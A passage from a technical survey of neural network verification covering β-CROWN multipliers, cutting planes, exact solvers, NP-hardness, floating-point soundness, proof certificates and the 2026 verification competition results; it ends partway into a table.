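Over the whole square this bound reaches 0.7 at (1, 1). But x1 + x2 is 2 at that point, so the neuron is active there and the point doesn't belong to the case. Every input that does belong makes −(x1 + x2) at least zero. Adding β times this quantity, for any β ≥ 0, therefore keeps the bound valid:

g ≤ (1 − β) x1 + (0.5 − β) x2 − 0.8

The highest value over the square is now |1 − β| + |0.5 − β| − 0.8. It is 0.7 for β = 0 and 0.2 for β = 0.25. For any β from 0.5 to 1 it is −0.3, which proves the property in this case. No multiplier can give a smaller value, because the original bound equals −0.3 at (1, −1), which satisfies the restriction. A β that is too large, such as 2, gives a valid but useless bound of 1.7.

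This is the idea behind β-CROWN, which supplies the β in α,β-CROWN. In a deep network, the input to the split neuron depends on earlier layers, so the verifier adds the β term when its backward calculation reaches that neuron, then continues substituting towards the inputs. Each split adds only one multiplier, and gradient steps can adjust the multipliers together with the slopes α. A graphics processor can then bound many cases at once.

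The multipliers also let the verifier close a case that is empty because the linear conditions from several splits contradict each other. Raising the right multipliers then lowers the bound without limit.

### Cutting planes

Cutting planes can tighten the bound without any split. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every possible counterexample satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN extends the multiplier method to such inequalities, which may involve neurons in several layers.

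The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which the previous section derived for the running example, is a useful cut. With a multiplier μ ≥ 0, it gives

g ≤ h1 + h2 − 2.5 + μ(2 − h1 − h2)

For μ = 1 the neurons cancel and the bound is −0.5, so proving the property requires no splitting. Useful cuts are much harder to find in a large network, but GCP-CROWN can take them from a mixed-integer solver, which generates cuts as it runs.

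BICCOS derives cuts from the cases that branch and bound has already closed. Let di be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the verifier has closed the case where neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive, any remaining counterexample must satisfy d3 ≤ d7. This cut can tighten the bounds in other open cases. BICCOS also checks whether the proof of a closed case still works without some of its splits, because a cut that involves fewer neurons excludes more cases. Using every cut would be wasteful because each one makes all later bounds slower to compute.

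### Reducing the number of cases

Depending on which neuron is split, the two resulting cases may both be settled immediately or both be as difficult as the original. Neurify uses gradients to estimate how strongly each unstable neuron affects the output and splits the most influential one first. FSB, a more recent rule, quickly scores every candidate, then computes bounds for splits on the highest-scoring few and keeps the most effective split. This takes longer per split but can avoid many later cases.

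Another way to save time is to skip some of the intermediate bounds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, treat the cases as a tree in which each split creates two branches. They found that the bound nearly always improves from one case to the next along a branch. On four of their five networks, it never got worse on at least 97 per cent of branches, and on the fifth the share was 72 per cent. Exceptions can occur because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for each case, which can give a looser bound.

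Their tool, BMiner, therefore splits several neurons at once and jumps down the branch, doubling the jump each time until it reaches a case it can prove. It then searches between the last two positions for the earliest provable case. If the first provable case is 20 splits down, this takes about ten bounds instead of 21. A second version uses the rate of improvement to predict where the bound will fall below zero. If the bound doesn't improve steadily, BMiner may waste time, but it still closes a case only after computing a bound that proves it.

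On 500 problems with handwritten digits and small colour photographs, BMiner cut the average running time by 17 to 30 per cent compared with leading tools, and by up to 44.7 per cent. Ren and colleagues recorded tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 for α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. BMiner's time saving is useful, but it does not change how quickly the number of cases can grow.

#### Clipping the region

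*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the linear bounds to remove inputs that need no further work. In the running example, the first bound is g ≤ x1 − 0.5, so the gap is negative wherever x1 is below 0.5, and the verifier can discard that three quarters of the square. A counterexample could exist only between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 1.

In the remaining strip, the input to each neuron lies between −0.5 and 2 instead of between −2 and 2. Recomputing the upper lines with these limits gives a bound of −0.1. Two bound computations now prove the property without any split.

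Clipping works with both input and neuron splitting. It also uses the linear constraints to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons, and it runs on graphics processors without an external solver. The α,β-CROWN team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that clipping reduced both problem size and total running time by more than 50 per cent on networks that certify the stability of a controlled system. Such systems have few inputs, which favours methods that remove parts of the input region, so the saving may be smaller for images.

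### Reluplex and conflict learning

Reluplex, a 2017 tool by Katz and colleagues, approaches the same problem by searching for a counterexample. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines reasoning about true-or-false choices and about numbers. For the running example, it looks for an input in the square and values of h1 and h2 that satisfy h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5.

Reluplex first finds values that satisfy the linear conditions, even if some ReLU outputs don't match their inputs. For example, it might choose the input (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.25, although both ReLUs receive 1 and should output 1. Reluplex then changes one of the mismatched values, restores the linear conditions, and repeats. If the values satisfy all the linear and ReLU conditions, they describe a counterexample. If Reluplex has to repair the same ReLU too many times, it splits that ReLU into its active and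 inactive cases.

In the running example, splitting gives the same three cases as before, and h1 + h2 stays below 2.5 in all of them, so the property holds. Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou, can sometimes avoid splitting a neuron, but it solves its linear conditions with a general algorithm that is slow on large networks. Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex.

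NeuralSAT takes another technique from logic solvers, conflict-driven clause learning. It represents the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable and uses bounds on the network to test each combination of choices. Suppose it has fixed neurons 3, 7, 12 and 20, and the bound shows that no counterexample remains. It then looks for the choices that caused this result. If neuron 3 being active and neuron 7 being inactive were enough, it records the rule

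neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 7 is active

Whenever NeuralSAT later makes neuron 3 active, it can make neuron 7 active without testing the alternative. If the rule had included all four choices, it would exclude only the case that the tool had just closed. Conflict learning therefore helps most when a few neurons explain the result. BICCOS uses the same kind of information but turns it into an inequality that tightens bounds.

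### Mixed-integer programming

A third exact method writes the whole network as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input a between l and u, a variable d that can be only 0 or 1 represents the neuron's state:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ a
h ≤ u d
h ≤ a − l(1 − d)

If d is 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If d is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal a. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a general solver can maximise the gap subject to them.

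The solver starts by allowing d to be any number between 0 and 1, which gives the same triangle as in the previous section. In the running example, the first solution is at (1, 0), with h1 = h2 = 1.5, d1 = d2 = 0.75 and a gap of 0.5. A value of 0.75 doesn't correspond to any state of a neuron, so the solver branches on d1 = 0 and d1 = 1. This is the same split as before, but the solver can also use the cuts, presolving rules and search strategies that developers of general solvers have built up over decades.

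The running time depends strongly on how tight the limits l and u are. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with limits computed by α-CROWN. Bound propagation with splitting is usually better for large networks, because general solvers make little use of graphics processors. Some tools combine the two methods by passing selected difficult cases to a mixed-integer solver.

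### Why no exact method is fast on every network

All these methods can take exponential time because a ReLU network can represent difficult logic problems. The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, which are variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal.

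Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction with four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. A literal has the value x, or 1 − x if it is negated. For each literal in a clause, the network adds

(2/3) ReLU(value − 1/2)

For each clause, it subtracts

ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3)

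When all the inputs are 0 or 1, a clause contributes the following amount:

| True literals in the clause | Added | Subtracted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Soltanalian proves that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum output is therefore m/3 if the formula has a solution and at most (m − 1)/3 if it doesn't. Subtracting m/3 − 1/6 from the output gives a gap whose maximum is +1/6 in the first case and at most −1/6 in the second. The safety property holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

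3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is also NP-complete. The construction shows that it is at least as hard as 3-SAT. It is no harder than other NP-complete problems, because a single linear program can confirm that a counterexample exists, given which neurons are active there. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

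No fast algorithm is known for NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved that none exists. The NP-completeness result concerns the hardest networks, and many trained networks are much easier to verify. Soltanalian shows that the hardness does not depend on precisely tuned weights. He adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and constant. For suitable formulas with at least 64 clauses, the noise leaves the answer unchanged with a probability above 99.96 per cent. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier can be fast on average over this noise for every starting network.

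#### Few inputs and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Having few inputs limits how many combinations of neuron states can occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 neurons, each neuron changes state along a straight line in the input plane. Three hundred lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 pieces, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable combinations. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists these pieces and solves a linear program in each. For d inputs and ℓ layers, including the output layer, with at most n neurons in each, its running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d).

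Froese and colleagues also argued that this simple method was essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, with a proof formalised in Lean 4, a computer proof checker.

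At least two published sets of lower bounds for verification have lost their support as a result:

- Froese and colleagues used the ETH to rule out algorithms for deciding whether a network's output is ever positive in which the exponent grows more slowly than the number of inputs. They derived similar limits for network depth, for Lipschitz constants, and for deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another.
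- *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) used it to rule out certain algorithms that run in less than exponential time and approximate the smallest harmful change to an input.

These limits may still be true. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, a statement that followed from the hypothesis doesn't become false when the hypothesis does. To settle the question, someone would have to prove the limits in another way or find a faster algorithm.

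The NP-completeness results still hold because they never relied on the ETH, and so do Froese and colleagues' other hardness theorems. Those theorems show that verification is unlikely to have an algorithm in which the number of inputs affects only a constant factor in the running time and not the exponent. They rely on a separate assumption, that two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are different. The ETH implies this assumption but can no longer be used to argue for it, and the assumption remains open.

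The refutation does not make verifiers faster in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The new algorithms apply to 3-SAT and close relatives, but not automatically to every NP-complete problem. Translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can require far more variables than the network has neurons, which could cancel the theoretical gain.

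### How to read a timeout

In practice, even a complete verifier runs under a time limit. If time runs out, the property may be true with some cases still unproved, or false with a counterexample not yet found. Another method might settle it in seconds. The running example needs five bounds with neuron splitting and CROWN, 15 with input splitting and intervals, and two with clipping.

The work done before a timeout can still be useful. If the verifier had stopped after the first split in the running example, it would have proved the property wherever x1 + x2 is at most zero, which is half of the square. The best input found would have a gap of −0.5, and the highest bound on an open case would be 0.5, so the largest gap would lie between them. The user could then continue with the open half, try a tighter bound there, or accept a proof for a smaller region, but would have to start again if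 the tool printed only "timeout".

The number of timeouts in a test depends on the time limit as well as the network. The VNN-COMP 2026 rules allow benchmark designers to choose, for example, six queries of one hour or 100 queries of 3.6 minutes. Readers can therefore learn little about a network from its timeout count unless they also know the time limit, the tool and the hardware.

Treating timeouts as failures makes a network look less safe than the evidence shows, and leaving them out can make it look safer. If a verifier proves the property for 60 of 100 images, finds counterexamples for 25 and runs out of time on 15, the property holds for between 60 and 75 per cent of the images. Dividing 60 by the 85 settled queries gives 71 per cent, which is a fair estimate only if the unsettled queries resemble the settled ones. They often don't, because queries whose largest gap is close to zero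 tend to take the longest.

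## Checking that the verifier's answer can be trusted

A verifier that finishes in time can still be wrong. If it returns "holds" but the deployed system fails within the region, the likely causes are a bug in the tool, rounding error, or a mismatch between the verified network and the deployed one. Rounding in the verifier's calculations may have pushed a bound below zero. With a mismatch, the proof may be correct for the network in the file, while the deployed system computes slightly different outputs.

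### Testing tools on known answers

Comparing tools' results exposes a false "holds" only if one of the tools finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "holds" for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* reports that these results later proved unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

The 2026 results leave a similar doubt. A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 vision-transformer queries, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have proved them all, but the benchmark's designers had removed queries for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false "holds" would probably go unnoticed.

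#### Planted counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* avoids depending on other tools by planting counterexamples in 26 small networks. For each network, it draws ten random inputs, puts a box around each, and chooses a point near a corner of the box as the counterexample. It then trains the network to misclassify each planted point, with a target lead of only 0.01 for the wrong class, and to classify correctly any other points that an attack finds in the box.

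After training, the designers ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They kept only the 206 of 260 planted points that every attack missed. The failing areas are tiny. In one network with boxes of radius 0.5, moving a planted point by about 0.00026 on average was enough to restore the correct answer. The benchmark also includes boxes without planted points, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

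The table gives the number of planted counterexamples for which each tool answered "holds", calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | False "holds" answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
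| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both computed bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers used the planted cases to fix the error. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

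The pooling error also shows why agreement between two tools can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on these false proofs because they used the same faulty code.

A tool can pass this test without being sound. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the transformers, so they were not tested on 20 of the 206 cases. On many of the others, the tools gave no definite answer, so there was no answer to check.

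#### Answers known from logic

Another benchmark with known answers is SAT ReLU. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random 3-SAT formula with between 2 and 100 variables, and a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Fifty of the formulas have a solution and fifty do not.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if the formula is true. The second output is positive when any input is strictly between 0 and 1. One expression that behaves this way is x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so its inputs must all be 0 or 1.

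The designer knows every answer, so a false "holds" can be detected even if no tool finds the solution. Four tools settled all 100 queries correctly in 2026. The competition still judged "holds" answers by checking whether other tools had found valid counterexamples, although Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using known answers in future.

#### What the competition's error counts mean

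The competition publishes one combined count of incorrect results and missing counterexamples. These are the figures for the main track:

| Tool | Count | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on planted counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
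| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Planted counterexamples |

The other five tools had none. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one, so it needed 15 correct answers to make up for one mistake.

The count combines two very different kinds of error. A false "holds" can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, whereas anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it once. Agate's 955 errors are probably mostly invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for output made them invalid. On safeNLP, Agate had 661 errors and 662 properties were false, which is consistent with Agate finding the violations but outputting incorrect counterexamples.

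That bug may not explain every error. Agate had 18 errors on the 21 cGAN properties, and other tools proved 8 of those properties, so at least 5 of Agate's errors must concern properties that hold. Only Agate's developer gives a cause, so the errors of NeuralSAT and nnenum could be false proofs, bad counterexamples or both.

A count of zero errors does not prove that a verifier is sound either, because the other tools may have missed a counterexample. Vibecheck settled 3,108 queries without a recorded error. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its record is good evidence that it works on problems like these, but weaker evidence that it works on layers and properties that the competition did not include.

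Developers can also test a tool's intermediate results. ACT does this by running the network on sampled inputs and checking that every neuron's value lies within the computed bounds. In the running example, h1 equals 2 at the input (1, 1), so a tool that computed an upper bound of 1.5 for h1 would have a bug. This test can expose an error even when the property is true and no counterexample exists, but it can miss a wrong bound that no sample violates.

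### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Double precision keeps 53. The number 2^53 + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it to 2^53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the result of a sum can depend on the order of its operations:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
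(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

The second result is correct. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, the same thing happens at 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

A verifier may perform millions of additions to compute one bound. If the true bound is slightly above zero, rounding can make it negative and produce a false proof. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the first sum above, it replaces 2^53 + 1 with the interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, the two nearest double-precision numbers. Subtracting 2^53 gives an interval from 0 to 2, which contains the correct answer.

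Rounding outward also loosens the bound slightly at every step, and the loss can add up. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding, on five image classifiers in single precision, and it certified almost nothing on four of them.

Not every tool takes this precaution in every mode. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, and offer GPU support for larger networks. Tools that pass cases to a general optimisation solver also depend on that solver's numerical shortcuts, which Szász and colleagues warn may break soundness.

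### When the deployed network computes something else

Even if the verifier's arithmetic is perfect, its bound may not hold for the deployed network. Suppose the verifier adds the three numbers above in the second order, with outward rounding. It gets an interval containing only 1, the exact sum. But a device that adds them in the first order outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen with intervals and zonotopes, and that CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness. A bound that is correct for the real-number network may therefore be wrong for the deployed one. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't help, because it only brings the bound closer to the real-number result.

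The order in which a device performs operations depends on the processor, the software library and even how many inputs the device handles at once. Parallel processors may change it from one run to the next. If the device always uses the same order and precision, a verifier can follow the same steps with outward rounding, and its bound then covers the device's output. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order. Adding numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

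Someone who controls a network's weights can exploit this difference. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, and each one wrongly certified some networks built to exploit it.

The risk looks much smaller for networks that nobody has manipulated. Murray took three ordinary image classifiers, certified them in exact arithmetic, and searched for nearby inputs that the single-precision network classified differently. Such inputs existed only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii normally used for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search over 8-bit images found none.

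Lower precision makes the problem worse. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found counterexamples at radii of up to 0.009. Changing the precision after verification can also change the network. Suppose the constant in the running example is 2.00000001 in a double-precision file. The largest gap is then −0.00000001, so the property holds. Converting the constant to single precision rounds it to 2, and the two classes tie at (1, 0).

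### Proofs that cover the deployed arithmetic

#### Verifying the program

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run, including its number types and mathematical library. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.0000029, so a proof that assumes it never falls would be wrong for the program.

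Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test cases in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to each by construction or through methods such as exhaustive testing. On average, eight general-purpose software verifiers answered 11 per cent of the cases correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them the source code of the mathematical functions helped little. They check the program itself, which is the right thing to check, but they are not yet a practical way to verify a whole image classifier.

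#### Adding execution error to a Lipschitz certificate

Murray adapts the Lipschitz certificate, which compares the intended class's lead with the most that a small input change can reduce it. Rounding makes a floating-point network's output change in small jumps, even between almost identical inputs, so the network has no useful Lipschitz constant. The method therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding error separately.

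In simplified form, let M be the computed lead over a rival at the reference input, K the Lipschitz constant of that lead, and r the radius. Let D be a limit on how far rounding can move the lead at any input in the region. The certificate is valid if

M > K r + 2D

The two D terms cover the errors at the reference input and the changed input. In the running example, A leads by 1.5 at (0.5, 0) and K is 2. Within a radius of 0.7, the lead can shrink by up to 1.4. That leaves 0.1 for the two errors, so the certificate is valid for any D below 0.05.

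Murray first checks that no value can become too large to store, then computes the limit on rounding error layer by layer. The method certifies each input in milliseconds. Allowing for rounding reduced certified accuracy very little except on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where measuring the network's real error in double precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. The theory covers fully connected networks with simple activations such as ReLU and requires a small Lipschitz constant.

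A program called Rocq checked the theory's proofs, many of which Murray developed with AI systems. Rocq checks each step regardless of who wrote it, but a person still has to confirm that the definitions and theorems express the intended claim. A separate Python program issues the certificates, and it has not been proved correct.

#### Fixed-point arithmetic

A third option is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where every number is a whole-number multiple of one small step, such as 1/1,024. Addition is exact unless the result is too large to store, so the order of additions doesn't matter. Each multiplication has a rounding error of known size. Szász and colleagues note that this makes sound verification of the deployed network possible. The developer has to choose the arithmetic before verification, and a proof for the original floating-point network doesn't carry over automatically.

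### Validating a counterexample

Rounding also complicates "violated" answers. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the conditions, including those on the input, by a small tolerance. This enlarged the input region, so a property that was true in the stated region could be judged violated.

Suppose the constant in the running example is 2.00005, so the largest gap in the square is −0.00005 and a correct verifier answers "holds". Another tool reports the input (1.0001, 0), where the gap is +0.00015. That point is outside the square but is within an input tolerance of 0.0001. If that tolerance were allowed, both answers would count as correct even though they contradict each other.

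For 2026, the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ignored the outputs that tools reported and ran each input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues describe three results:

- If the recomputed outputs satisfy the counterexample conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct. Any tool that answered "holds" for the same query receives a penalty.
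- If the outputs miss the conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool earns full points, but the counterexample cannot be used against a "holds" answer.
- If the outputs miss by more, or the input is outside the region, the answer is incorrect.

The output tolerance protects a tool that found a real counterexample near a tie but computed slightly different logits from ONNX Runtime. It also lets contradictory answers both earn points. In the example, the input (1, 0) has a gap of −0.00005, so a tool that reported it as a counterexample would get full credit, and so would the tool that proved the property.

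Something like this seems to have happened in the competition. A cruise-control benchmark had 50 queries. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 "holds" answers and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, and neither tool was penalized. That is 51 credited answers for 50 queries, so the two tools received credit for contradictory answers on at least one query.

Fixing the software version makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but ONNX Runtime's results also contain rounding errors. Anyone who plans to deploy the network elsewhere should run the counterexample there.

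### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier answers "holds", it can also produce a certificate, which is a record of its proof. A separate program then checks the certificate. This checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not have to search for the proof.

For a ReLU network, the certificate lists the cases into which the verifier split the problem and gives a set of multipliers for each one. In each case, multiplying the linear conditions by their multipliers and adding the results must produce a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

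In the running example with the constant 2.5, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 to be at least 2.5. The certificate has three cases:

| Case | Conditions on h1 and h2 | Multipliers for the input limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | h1 = 0, h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 1/2 for x1 ≤ 1, 1/2 for −x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = 0 | 1 for x1 ≤ 1, 1 for x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
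| Both active | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2 | 2 for x1 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |

Each result contradicts the requirement of at least 2.5. A checker reads the original network and query, then does the following:

1. It confirms that every split includes both states of the neuron, so that no case is missing.
2. It confirms that the multipliers for inequalities are not negative, and recomputes each sum.
3. It checks any intermediate bounds. The first row uses a straight line that is valid only if the second neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so the certificate must prove that range as well.

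The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. A bug or rounding error in the verifier may cause the checker to reject a certificate, but a correct checker will never accept a false proof.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. On ACAS Xu networks, the tool produced a certificate for almost every proved property. This added little running time because the solver already computes the multipliers. Storage can be a bigger problem. If a network has 10,000 neurons and the proof has 2,000 cases, a certificate with one multiplier per neuron in each case would contain 20 million numbers, or about 160 megabytes in double precision.

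*SoundnessBench* argues that a verifier's proofs can confirm only that verifier's own answers, so they cannot be used to test the many tools that produce no proofs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) addresses this with a proof format that different verifiers can write. A proof in this format records the tree of neuron states, and the checker must prove each final case. This makes proofs easier to produce but slower to check, and the checking time adds to the overhead.

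TorchLean (2026) brings the network's definition, its 32-bit arithmetic and the certificate checker into Lean 4, a proof checker for mathematics. The aim is for the proof to apply to the same network that runs, which a certificate checked only against real-number arithmetic does not ensure.

The competition does not yet require certificates for "holds" answers. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

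### A checklist for accepting a result

1. Keep the exact network file, query, tool version, numerical precision and hardware settings, so that someone else can repeat the run.
2. Test the tool on a false property with the same types of layer. One way is to enlarge the region until it includes an input that the network misclassifies. If the tool still answers "holds", reject its other results too.
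3. Ask for the computed bound as well as the verdict. A bound of −0.5 usually leaves ample room for rounding in a small network, while −0.0000001 in single precision may leave none.
4. Run a certificate through an independent checker. If the tool produces no certificates, repeat the query with a second tool that does not use the same library to compute bounds.
5. Compare the verified network with the deployed one, including any scaling of the inputs, compression of the weights and change of precision.
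6. Fix the order of operations on the device and verify that exact calculation, or use a proof that includes a limit on execution error.
7. If the answer is "violated", check that the input lies inside the region and run it on the deployed system. If the result is nearly a tie, repeat the run with the batch sizes and hardware that the system will use.

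## What verifiers can settle today and how training changes it

The annual competition provides the best public record of how much verifiers can settle within a time limit. In 2026, the main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, grouped into 24 benchmarks, and the winning tool settled 94 per cent of the queries. That figure is useful for comparing tools, but it poorly predicts how a verifier will perform on a network from outside the competition.

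### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part, up from seven in the 2025 results that Kaulen and colleagues published. Each team chose one of three equally priced cloud machines. Ten tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. Each tool's developers chose its settings.

Tools are ranked by the sum of their benchmark scores, not directly by the number of queries they settle. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives 100 and the others receive a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. With 24 benchmarks, the highest possible score is 2,400. The table gives the figures Ladner and colleagues report for the four leading tools and the baseline, SuperSimple.

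| Tool | Holds | Violated | Total settled | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 665.3 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second in its first year. It combines most of the methods in the previous sections, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, and adds a way of splitting cases on graphics processors that its developers think may be new. It had the best score, or shared it, on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. Two people with an AI coding tool can now build in two months a verifier that nearly matches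 one that a large team has developed for years.

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Splitting and tighter bounds therefore matter far more for proving properties than for refuting them. The 27 per cent somewhat understates what simple bounds can prove, because some benchmark designers had removed the queries that CROWN could prove.

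### Why these shares do not carry over to other networks

A third of the queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of them. Without safeNLP, the share of queries settled falls to 91 per cent for α,β-CROWN and 88 per cent for Vibecheck, and from 46 to 32 per cent for SuperSimple.

The designers also selected the queries, in ways that can make a benchmark easier or harder than ordinary use:

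- For the vision transformers, they removed images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 random starts, and images that a method like CROWN could easily prove.
- For two benchmarks of colour photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that CROWN could prove. They kept some with counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total in CIFAR-100, to catch unsound tools.
- For the electric power networks, they adjusted the size of the input change and the permitted violation until a simple attack no longer succeeded.

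Many of the benchmark designers also develop competing tools, and a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. Developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them, but a company with its own network usually has to use a tool's default settings.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight verifiers from the 2021–2022 competition generation under those conditions. He used 79 image classifiers from earlier research and checked 100 images for each, mainly at an L-infinity radius of 0.012, or about three grey levels. The table shows the combined results of the three GPU-based tools on the ReLU networks without max-pooling layers.

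| Images | Queries | Holds | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
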